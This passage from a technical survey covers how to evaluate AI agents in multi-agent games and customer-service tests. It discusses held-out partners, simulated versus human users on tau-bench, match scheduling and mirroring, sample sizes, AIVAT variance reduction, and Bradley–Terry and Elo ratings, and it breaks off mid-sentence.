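The winner used a hand-written policy for particular substrates. To find out what the contest had rewarded, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to need. They then used a statistical model to estimate each entry's level of each ability from the scores. Top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that needed none of these abilities, and some lower-placed entries were better at certain kinds of cooperation.

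Held-out partners therefore protect only against tuning to the partners. Melting Pot assumes that agents already know the world, and a team can use that knowledge to collect rewards without cooperating with anyone. The conclusion depends on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues want to refine. However, an evaluator can guard against the problem by first checking that cooperative agents earn more than selfish ones in each scenario.

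An agent's own return also doesn't measure how the other agents fared. An agent could earn a high return by taking from unfamiliar counterparties. The organisers' *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the tested agents' returns with the background agents' returns, and argues for measuring more than the tested agents' average return.

The Concordia contest applied the idea to agents that talk. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, which had 197 participants and 25 submitting teams. The agents haggled over fruit, agreed on a pub, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and took part in a reality show made up of simple games. Every team had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and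 submitted only the code around it, such as memory and prompts, so differences between entries came from that code.

Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 held-out scenarios. Agents first played with background players that the organisers had kept back, and later the best submissions played with one another. Scores ran from 0, the lowest possible result in a scenario, to 1, the highest, and averaged 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally. Persuasion, negotiation and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario needed it.

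Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that those agents had overfitted to the public scenarios. But some of the held-out scenarios included uncooperative players and the public ones did not, so part of the drop may have come from harder scenarios. To measure overfitting, an evaluator has to make the public and held-out sets similarly difficult, for instance by writing all the scenarios first and then splitting them at random.

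Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the contest is better evidence about how to build such a test than about how well current agents cooperate.

### Simulated users

Most tests of agents that serve customers use a language model to play the customers. These simulated customers are counterparties too, and they may not behave like real ones.

Most of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The simulated customer gets written instructions, such as to return one item and exchange another. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state.

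Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and attempted all 115 shop tasks three times with each simulated customer. It succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the same agent's score by about nine points by switching to a different simulated customer.

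They then replaced the simulator with people. They ran GPT-4o against itself five times on each task, sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successes, and chose three from each level, for 18 in total. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants.

On these 18 tasks, the agent's success rate was 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with people. The 67.8% is not a fair comparison because the 18 tasks were a harder selection, with three each at simulated success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, which average 50%.

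That small difference is the net result of larger ones that partly cancel. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this is probably chance, because the tasks were sorted by their simulator results, and an agent that can do a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about one case in six. Running the simulator again on the same 18 tasks would show how much is chance.

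The agent's success rate also varied with who the participants were. Among the Americans, it succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second of these groups had only 22 people. Differences between the four countries were not statistically significant. A test that uses one simulated customer with one way of talking can't reveal gaps like these.

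*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Three separate groups of people covered every task. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attributed the lower rates to those four models' trouble following the task instructions.

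The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. A real customer might open with a short request for help with a return, while a simulator tends to give a name, an email address and an order number at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. People were also quicker to blame the agent when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", since the agent rarely has to ask for missing information or calm anyone down.

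The people in these studies were themselves standing in for real customers. They were paid volunteers following a script, with no real order at stake, and a customer who had lost money might be more persistent or less patient. The database check is also imperfect, since people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures.

### Calibrating simulators

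Researchers have tried to make simulated users match people, and they measure the match in the agent's results as well as in the style of conversation. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the tasks into groups by difficulty, compares the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people inside each group, and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\,\big|$$

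where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half hard. An agent succeeds in 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones with simulated users, and in 60% of both with people. The overall success rate is 60% either way, but the ECE is 0.20.

Asking a simulator to act more like a person can make this error worse. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found between it and people. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29 in a trial of 50 tasks.

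Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same problem on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the agent succeeded with people 61% of the time. Their system, CUE, turns a record of a real conversation into instructions that tell a language model how that person behaves, and it can also invent new people in the same way. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the invented customers, the agent's success rate was 10 percentage points away from its rate with people, compared with 9 points without added instructions. CUE narrowed the gap from 21 points to 12 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but widened it from 21 to 32 with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Other methods that made the customers more lifelike often did worse than adding nothing.

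Training a model to play the customer has given better results. The 9-billion-parameter simulator in *MIMESIS* (2026) had an ECE of 0.069 on τ-bench, compared with 0.135 for another trained simulator and 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.081 between groups of people, so this simulator may be about as close to people as one group of people is to another. A low error on τ-bench customers doesn't guarantee a low error on other kinds of user, such as patients or programmers.

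An error that raises every agent's score equally doesn't affect their ranking. But the errors are probably unequal, because an agent that is good at drawing information out of vague customers gets no credit for it when a simulated customer volunteers everything. Kantharuban and Mueller didn't test whether a better-calibrated simulator also ranks agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulators, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

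The measures that researchers use to approve a simulator can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users that asked agents to build things such as web apps and games. One fault made the user accept broken work, and another made it favour a particular agent. Measures adapted from four earlier studies caught at most six of the ten. None caught the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranking. The team's new measures caught all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team also chose the faults.

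In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that came closest to a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users. Someone comparing agents should therefore choose a simulator that reproduces a known ranking, while someone predicting how customers will react should choose one that behaves like them.

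## Arranging matches so that luck, seat and setting cancel out

After fixing the pool, the evaluator has to schedule who meets whom, in which seat, with which cards or starting position, and how many times. A careless schedule can give one agent several points it didn't earn, or leave too much noise to tell a better agent from a worse one.

### Round robins and sampled pairs

In a full round robin, every agent plays every other agent equally often. Each agent faces the same mix of opponents, except that it never plays itself, so an evaluator can fairly compare their plain averages. The drawback is cost, because *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 741 for 39. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle run language models against one another in ten games.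 Each pair can play up to 40 to 200 matches, depending on the game. Playing the pairs among 39 models up to those limits would have taken 384,200 matches and $3.8 million in model calls.

The simplest way to shorten a tournament is to play fewer matches per pair. Plomecka and colleagues tested the effect of this on an earlier chess tournament in which each pair of 18 models played 40 games, 6,120 in all. They replayed it many times with 24% of the games, spread evenly over the pairs. The short version put 97.9% of pairs in the same order as the full one, but it produced the same top five only 54.5% of the time. The full tournament couldn't separate the two best models even after 680 games each. Game Arena's scheduler gives most matches to closely matched pairs, which makes plain averages unfair and requires the fitted ratings that the next section explains.

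In games with more than two players, an evaluator usually has to sample from the possible groups of players. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests 12 models on ten strategy board games, including Splendor and 7 Wonders, with three players per match. Twelve models can form 220 trios, but each game got only 48 matches. Every model played 12 of them, four in each seat, and so met each of its 11 rivals about twice on average. With so few meetings, one model can easily draw harder rivals than another, so it helps if the evaluator publishes how often each pair met.

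### Seat rotation

Dark Hex is a version of Hex in which players can't see an opponent's stone until they try to place their own on the same cell. Plomecka and colleagues report that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games in Kaggle's data. If two equally good agents play each other and one moves first in 80% of the games, that agent will win about 0.8 × 61.6 + 0.2 × 38.4 = 57% of them, and a reader of the results would think it was the stronger agent.

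The advantage of moving first varies between games. In Four in a Row, the first player can always force a win, while perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The advantage also depends on who is playing, because weak players often fail to turn it into a win when strong players would.

Two-player schedules usually cancel seat advantage by having each pair play half its matches in each order. Three players can be seated in six ways, and many schedules use only the three rotations of a single order. Each agent then plays each seat once, but always with the same rival on its left. This matters in 7 Wonders because players pass cards to their neighbours.

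*LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) first ran 10,000 games for each type of simple program and found that the opening player won most often in both two-player and three-player games. It then reported the language models' results separately for fixed seats. Reporting by seat suits an agent that will only ever hold one role, such as a buying agent, as long as the evaluator compares it with other agents in the same role.

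Balancing the seats removes a bias but barely reduces the effect of luck. If two equal agents play Dark Hex in random seats, the variance of a single result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the schedule fixes the seats, one seat wins 61.6% of the time and the variance is 0.616 × 0.384 = 0.237, only 5% lower. To reduce the effect of luck substantially, the evaluator also has to control the random events.

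### Shared seeds and mirrored matches

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its "random" events, so two matches with the same seed start with the same cards or the same map. Evaluators use shared seeds in two ways.

Firstly, a shared seed helps to compare agents that never meet. The Eurogame arena tested three conventional game-playing programs by giving each its own 60 matches. The seeds, opponents and seats were identical across the three sets, and only the program changed. If *X* and *Y* are two agents' payoffs on the same seed, then

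$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between them. A kind starting position helps both agents, so *ρ* is usually positive and the difference between them is less noisy than it would be on separate seeds.

Two agents can also play a mirrored match, in which they play each other twice on the same seed with the seats swapped. Duplicate poker is the best-known example. Suppose agent A holds two aces against B's two kings and wins 60 chips. They then replay the deal with the hands swapped, and B wins only 40 chips with the aces. A is 20 chips ahead, and the lead can't come from the deal because each agent held the aces once.

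*Game Arena* (2026) tests language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The organisers shuffle the decks for 100 hands in advance, and the models play the whole sequence twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Shuffling in advance also ensures that both runs use the same cards. If a program generated random numbers during play, one extra draw by one player could change every later card. The organisers also reset both players' chips before each hand, so a lucky early win doesn't give anyone a bigger stack later.

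The players must not remember the first match during the second, or they will know which cards are coming. An evaluator can reset a program's memory but not a person's. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes how the organisers of two well-known contests between poker programs and professionals put the professionals in pairs. The two members of a pair played opposite sides of the same hands against the computer, in separate rooms. If an agent learns from one match to the next, wiping its memory removes part of the skill under test, so the evaluator can instead start both matches from the same saved copy of its memory.

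### What mirroring saves

Let *X*₁ be the agent's payoff in one match and *X*₂ its payoff in the mirrored one, each with variance *σ*². The variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}(1+\rho)$$

The average of two independent matches has variance *σ*²/2, so mirroring multiplies the variance by 1 + *ρ*. With *ρ* = −0.6, the evaluator needs only 40% as many matches for the same precision. For two equal agents in a game without draws, *ρ* = −0.6 means that each wins one match in 80% of the mirrored pairs, because the deal or the seat usually decides the result.

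Mirroring increases the noise when *ρ* is positive. Suppose the seed picks the subject of a negotiation, and one agent is better than its rival at haggling over cars, whether it is buying or selling. When the subject is cars, that agent tends to do well in both halves, so the second half adds little information. The evaluator would learn more from two matches on different subjects, and can still balance the seats by swapping them across the whole schedule.

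The gains measured in Game Arena are much smaller than in the −0.6 example. When Plomecka and colleagues treated mirrored matches as pairs, the confidence intervals shrank to 88% of their earlier width in a bargaining game and to 90% in poker. Squaring those figures gives about 0.8, so by the formula *ρ* was about −0.2 in both games and mirroring reduced the matches needed by about a fifth. Across all ten games, the intervals on the overall ratings were, on average, as wide as before. Schmid also calls the improvement from duplicate poker modest. The deal is only part of the luck in poker, since good players bluff at random and two players may play the same cards quite differently.

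### How many matches to play

For a win rate *p* over *n* independent matches, a 95% confidence interval is about *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *n* with a half-width of *h* gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

Near *p* = 0.5, a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 matches. Halving the width takes four times as many. The table gives the numbers with and without mirroring.

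| Half-width of the interval | Independent matches | Mirrored, *ρ* = −0.2 | Mirrored, *ρ* = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 78 | 40 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 308 | 154 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,922 | 962 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 7,684 | 3,842 |

Detecting a difference takes more matches than the table suggests. If an agent truly wins 52% of its matches, a sample of 2,401 matches will show a significant lead only about half the time, because about half of such samples come out below 52%. It takes about 4,900 matches to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

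Game Arena's limits on matches per pair give wide intervals by this standard, ±15 points for 40 matches and ±7 for 200. Plomecka and colleagues say they chose the limits for practical reasons and didn't derive them statistically. An agent's overall average is more precise because it pools matches against dozens of opponents, but the result between two closely matched agents often stays undecided. A 100-hand poker match cost about $35.50 in model calls, so an interval of ±5 points for one pair would cost about $13,700 and an interval of ±1 point about $341,000.

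These figures apply only to independent results, and schedules often produce linked ones. A mirrored pair counts as one measurement, and so does a three-player match, because one player's good result means a worse one for somebody else. The Eurogame arena therefore estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole matches from the record 5,000 times per game and measuring how much the scores vary. Counting linked results separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In two of Game Arena's games, two copies of one model play two copies of another. When Plomecka and colleagues counted each of these matches as four results, their average interval was 8% narrower, even though the number of matches was the same.

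When payoffs are amounts rather than wins and losses, the formula becomes *n* = (1.96*σ*/*h*)², where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single payoff and *h* is the margin of error. In 2015, a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In a similar form of the game, the standard deviation of a single hand is about 26 chips when the big blind is 2 chips. A loss of 9 big blinds per 100 hands is 0.18 chips per hand, and a margin of error that size requires (1.96 × 26 / 0.18)², or about 80,000, hands.

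### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

When playing more hands is impractical, the evaluator can estimate how lucky each hand was and subtract the luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most powerful version of this idea for games with hidden information. The method, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", requires a value function, which estimates how much the agent will win on average from any point in the game. It also requires the agent's strategy, meaning the probability of each action the agent could take at each decision.

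The first step corrects for chance events. Suppose one card is still to come. The value function is +30 chips if the card helps the agent, which happens one time in four, and −2 if it doesn't. The average value before the card is dealt is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × (−2) = 6. If the good card comes, AIVAT adds 6 − 30 = −24 to the agent's result, and if it doesn't, AIVAT adds 6 − (−2) = +8. An agent that gets the good card and wins 34 chips therefore has an adjusted result of 34 − 24 = 10.

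AIVAT's second step subtracts the luck in the agent's own random choices in the same way. If the agent's strategy is to bluff one time in ten in some position, then chance decides whether it bluffs in a given hand, and the evaluator knows the odds. AIVAT can't do this for the opponent, whose probabilities are unknown.

The third step averages over the hidden cards that the agent could have held. The opponent never saw the agent's cards, so it would have acted the same way whatever they were. Suppose that the agent bets to the end and the opponent calls with a pair of kings, with 50 chips at stake for each player. Given its strategy, an agent that bets like this has a better hand three times in four and is bluffing otherwise. AIVAT replaces the actual win or loss with 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 50 = 25 chips, whichever hand the agent really had. With all three steps, the estimate for a finished hand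 *z* is

$$\text{AIVAT}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z' \in W} \pi(z')\,v(z')}{\sum_{z' \in W} \pi(z')} + \sum_{H} k_H(z)$$

Here *W* is the set of hands that would have looked identical to the opponent, *v*(*z*′) is the agent's payoff in one of them, and *π*(*z*′) is the probability that the deal and the agent's own choices produce it. Each *k* is a correction from the first two steps. AIVAT also averages these corrections over the hidden cards that were possible at that point.

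Each correction averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many hands it averages out to the agent's true return. In the example, 0.25 × (−24) + 0.75 × 8 = 0. This holds even with a poor value function, which only removes less of the noise. If the function had given +20 and +4 instead, the average before the card would be 8 and the corrections would be −12 and +4, which still average zero. An agent also can't raise its score by playing to suit the method.

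Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on one million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, with the same strategy in both seats, so the true average was zero.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Share of the hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| Correcting for chance events only | 21.29 | 67% |
| Also averaging over hidden cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

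AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth of the data gives the same precision. The gain was nearly the same against a much stronger opponent. The experiments also treated the seat assignment as a chance event, a coin toss before the first card, and applied a separate correction for it.

Researchers have since used AIVAT to evaluate matches between programs and people. Pluribus, a six-player poker program, played 10,000 hands against five people at a time. Its chip results showed an average loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88, which is compatible with a clear win or a heavy loss. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is 1.9 standard errors above zero, enough to pass a one-sided test at the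 5% level but just short of passing a two-sided one.

The method is harder to use on language models. The evaluator of a poker program can look up the probabilities with which it would have taken each action, for every hand it might have held. To estimate them for a language model, the evaluator would have to prompt it many times with each possible hand at each decision. Without these probabilities, the evaluator can correct only for chance, which in the table reduces the number of hands needed by a third. This correction also works outside poker. For example, an evaluator who draws buyers' spending limits from a known distribution can subtract the luck of a generous limit from a bargaining result.

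### Value functions chosen after the match

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds for any value function, as long as the evaluator chooses the function before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, found that choosing it afterward can bias the estimate. The corrections average zero over all the cards that could have been dealt, but an evaluator who knows which cards were dealt can set the values of those cards to produce any corrections they like.

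Researchers used the public records of the Pluribus experiment, which include 13 human players. They first tuned a value function to make the estimates as consistent as possible, as earlier work had recommended. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, in a zero-sum game where 0.1 is an immense win rate. Next they tuned separate functions to make each player appear to win and then to lose, and succeeded in every case with overwhelming statistical significance.

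Sandholm is one of the two creators of Pluribus. He and Kim write that the original result was correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that went wrong in this way. The remedy is to settle on the value function before anyone sees the evaluation data. If there is no other data to learn it from, the evaluator can split the hands into ten parts and score each part with a function learned from the other nine, as Kim and Sandholm did in their next experiment.

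In that experiment, Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands where the value function's estimates were uncertain. This cut the standard error from 99 to 75, so the same precision would take 43% fewer hands. But the unweighted estimate was less precise than simply counting chips, which gave a standard error of 88. Compared with chip counting, the saving in hands is about 27%. Kim and Sandholm also lacked Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for chance, and their result is far less precise than the original AIVAT figure of 25.

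Unequal weights can also bring back bias. If the value function's estimates are most certain for small pots, an agent that earns its money in big ones will look worse than it is. Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at 3 thousandths of a big blind, which is small compared with the reduction of 24 thousandths in the standard error. An evaluator who uses such weights should report the estimated bias and the reduction in standard error, along with the unweighted result.

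### What a good schedule cannot remove

Mirroring cancels an advantage only if it changes sides between the two halves. A better harness, the software that connects a model to the game, can favour the same agent in both halves and so still affect the result. Plomecka and colleagues re-entered eight models in Game Arena with an updated harness, and all eight gained between 21 and 101 rating points. A model that gains 101 points wins about 64% of the time against an opponent it was previously even with.

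The confidence interval also does not account for the choice of games. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first of 39 models across Game Arena's ten games, and its interval lay entirely above every other model's. It still came last in one of those games, Dots and Boxes. More matches would narrow its interval further, but a different mix of games could still move it down the ranking.

A badly chosen pool causes the same problem. The company from the earlier example could run 10,000 mirrored matches against a pool with too many easy sellers and choose agent C over agent A with great confidence, even if A would do better against the company's real sellers.

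## Turning results into ratings with Bradley–Terry and Elo

Most Game Arena matches are between models of similar strength, so strong models often play other strong models. Win rates alone therefore understate strong models' skill and overstate weak models' skill. Ratings correct for this because the difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

On the scale that most leaderboards use, an agent rated $R_i$ beats an agent rated $R_j$ with probability

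$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

An agent rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of their matches, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. Suppose one agent wins 76 of 100 matches against opponents rated 1,000, and another wins 50 of 100 against opponents rated 1,400. The first has the better record, but its results imply a rating of about 1,200, while the second's imply 1,400. The second should therefore win about 76% of matches between the two, even if they have never met.

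The example assumes that the evaluator already has the opponents' ratings. Usually nobody has them, so the evaluator has to estimate everyone's rating at once from the same results.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to do this comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each agent has a strength *γ*, a positive number, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

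Under the Bradley–Terry model, an agent with three times its opponent's strength $\gamma$ wins three matches in four on average. Setting $R = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$ turns the model into the Elo rating formula above.

To fit the model, the evaluator looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, with a draw counting as half a win for each side, the logarithm of that probability is

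$$\ell(\gamma) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

At the maximum, the slope of *ℓ* is zero for every agent. With $n_{ij}$ for the number of matches between *i* and *j*, that condition works out to

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

The left side is the number of matches agent *i* won, and the right side is the number it was expected to win, given its strength and its opponents. An agent that played weak opponents is expected to win often, so beating them many times does little for its rating.

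Computers solve these equations by repetition. Every strength starts at 1, and each round replaces it with

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

Suppose agent F beat G in 12 of 20 matches, G beat H in 72 of 80, and F and H never met. G won 80% of its matches overall and F only 60%, so a table of win rates would rank G first.

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
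| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one round | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| After two rounds | 1.68 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| Final proportions | 13.5 | 9 | 1 |

G leads after the first round because every opponent started out counted as equally strong. In the next round H counts as weak, so G's wins over it are worth less and F moves ahead. In the final ratings, F is 70 points above G and 452 above H. The fit predicts that F would beat H 93% of the time. That prediction assumes that strength carries over from one pairing to the next. The assumption fails when results contain cycles, which a later section covers.

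To account for seats, an evaluator can also add a fixed bonus to the rating of whoever moves first and estimate it along with the strengths. The first player's 61.6% win rate in Dark Hex corresponds to a bonus of about 82 points if the players are equally strong. The bonus matters much less if every pair splits its matches evenly between the two seats.

### Elo updates

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players, whose results arrive one game at a time. After each match, a player's rating changes by

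$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(s - E)$$

where *s* is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), *E* is the win probability that the ratings predicted, and *K* is a constant that sets the size of the change. Take a player rated 1,600 against one rated 1,400, with *K* = 32. The favourite's expected score is 0.76. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), or 7.7 points, and if it loses, it drops 24.3. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The two changes balance when the favourite wins 76% of the time, since 0.76 × 7.7 = 0.24 × 24.3.

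Elo's rule is an approximate way of fitting Bradley–Terry. The slope of a single match's log-probability with respect to the rating $R_i$ is $(\ln 10/400)(s - E)$, which is Elo's correction apart from a constant. Each update therefore moves both ratings slightly in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as stochastic gradient descent with *K* as the step size. A larger *K* makes ratings respond faster to real changes in skill, but also makes them more sensitive to luck. Systems such as Glicko and TrueSkill, covered in the next section, adjust the step size according to how uncertain a player's rating is.

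Fitting all the results together avoids having to choose *K*. As *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) points out, it also removes the need to guess a newcomer's starting rating, because the evaluator can add the newcomer's results and fit again.

### Why the order of matches changes an Elo rating

Elo ratings depend on the order of results. If two agents start level, with *K* = 32, and each wins five of ten matches, their final ratings depend on who won first. An agent that wins the first five and loses the rest finishes 50 points behind, because it gains at most 16 points for each win but loses about 22 in its first defeat, when it is the favourite. An agent that loses the first five and wins the rest finishes 50 points ahead. Bradley–Terry rates the two agents equal in both cases.

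Online Elo gives recent results more weight. This can be useful for rating a person, since a player who has won the last five games may well have improved. An AI model whose weights, prompt and tools stay fixed doesn't improve between matches, so the order of its results reflects the schedule rather than any change in skill. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which compares image and video generators, suggests that online Elo may suit competitions in which players have fewer than 100 matches a year, but refits its own ratings with Bradley–Terry. *SciArena* (2025), where people vote on answers to scientific questions, also uses Bradley–Terry.

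Another remedy is to keep Elo's rule but average the final ratings over many random orderings of the matches. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) does this with 1,000 results between two models, using up to 10,000 orders and starting both models at 1,400 each time. Averaging removes the effect of any one order, but the average still depends on *K*. Refitting uses the same data and doesn't require choosing *K*, so it is the better default when the agents don't change and the evaluator has kept the full record.

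### What the data must satisfy

Ratings can compare two agents only if a chain of matches connects them. If two groups of agents have each played only among themselves, the evaluator can add 500 points to every rating in one group without changing the predicted result of any match within either group. The data therefore can't show which group is stronger.

If one group of agents wins every match against another, Bradley–Terry can't give a finite estimate of the gap between them, because a wider gap always makes those results more probable. The ratings are finite only if, for every way of dividing the agents into two groups, each group has at least one win or draw against the other. A single agent that has won all its matches violates this condition, because no other agent has won or drawn against it.

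Evaluators get a finite answer by adding information that isn't in the results. One option is a penalty on extreme strengths. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) maximises

$$\ell(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad \theta_i = \ln \gamma_i$$

with *λ* = 0.01. Another option is a virtual draw, an invented match that the agent neither won nor lost. The choice can matter more than the matches do. Suppose an agent has won all ten of its matches against a single opponent.

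| Method | Lead over the opponent (points) |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry alone | infinite |
| Penalty with *λ* = 0.001 | 1,260 |
| Penalty with *λ* = 0.01 | 910 |
| One virtual draw | 530 |
| Online Elo, *K* = 32 | 220 |
| Online Elo, *K* = 16 | 130 |

The results are the same in every row. The evaluator can conclude that the agent is a good deal stronger than its opponent, but the size of the lead depends mostly on the method. The lead also grows with the number of matches, even if the win rate stays at 100%. With one virtual draw, 100 wins in 100 matches would give a lead of 920 points.

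A penalty can also hide the fact that two groups of agents never played each other. It pulls strengths towards zero, which gives both groups the same average rating. The leaderboard then ranks agents from the two groups against each other, although the comparison rests only on the penalty. Before publishing ratings, an evaluator should check that the matches connect every agent to every other. A later section covers the further problems of combining two separately fitted scales.

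Too strong a penalty also squeezes the ratings together. To profile the models' skills, Plomecka and colleagues fitted each game separately with a heavy penalty, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings ranged from 0.6 to 9.9 points across games. On the leaderboards for the same games, the gap ranged from 317 to 1,648 points. The order of the models was nearly the same, but a lead of 9.9 points predicts a win rate of only 51%.

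### Choosing a zero point

Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no predictions, so a rating of 1,600 means nothing by itself. To make ratings comparable from month to month, the evaluator has to hold something fixed.

In a few games, perfect play can serve as the zero point of the rating scale. In his study of Hex, Jones gave a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. A network rated −200 would then score 24% against perfect play. The gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points with each step up in board size, so a point covers a smaller share of that gap on a larger board.

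Most games have no perfect player to compare with, but an evaluator can freeze the opponents. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, asked AI agents to write programs for 12 games from an annual student competition at Tsinghua University. The opponents are 1,920 archived programs, most of them by human contestants, and their ratings never change. The new program's rating *r* is then the only unknown, and it solves

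$$\sum_m p(r, r_m) + p(r, \bar r) = \sum_m s_m + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $p(r, r_m)$ is the expected score against the opponent in match *m*, $s_m$ is the actual score, and $\bar r$ is the pool's average rating. The extra terms represent one virtual draw against an average opponent. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, reached first place in six of the 12 games.

The fixed ratings make scores from different years comparable, but the pool in this test isn't held out. The AI agents could play the full pool up to 16 times while they revised their programs, and the reported rating is the best from the whole run. Yang and colleagues say that the results don't measure performance against unseen opponents, and that first place doesn't prove a program would beat the human leader head to head. A frozen pool also can't distinguish between programs that win every match.

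Another choice is a single agent as the anchor. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) rates language models by having a judge choose between their answers, and fixes one ordinary model at 1,000. That model lies in the middle of the group under comparison, which keeps the intervals at about ±30 to 39 points. The position matters because every rating is then a distance from the anchor. If two agents play *n* matches and one wins with probability *p*, the standard error of the gap between their ratings is about

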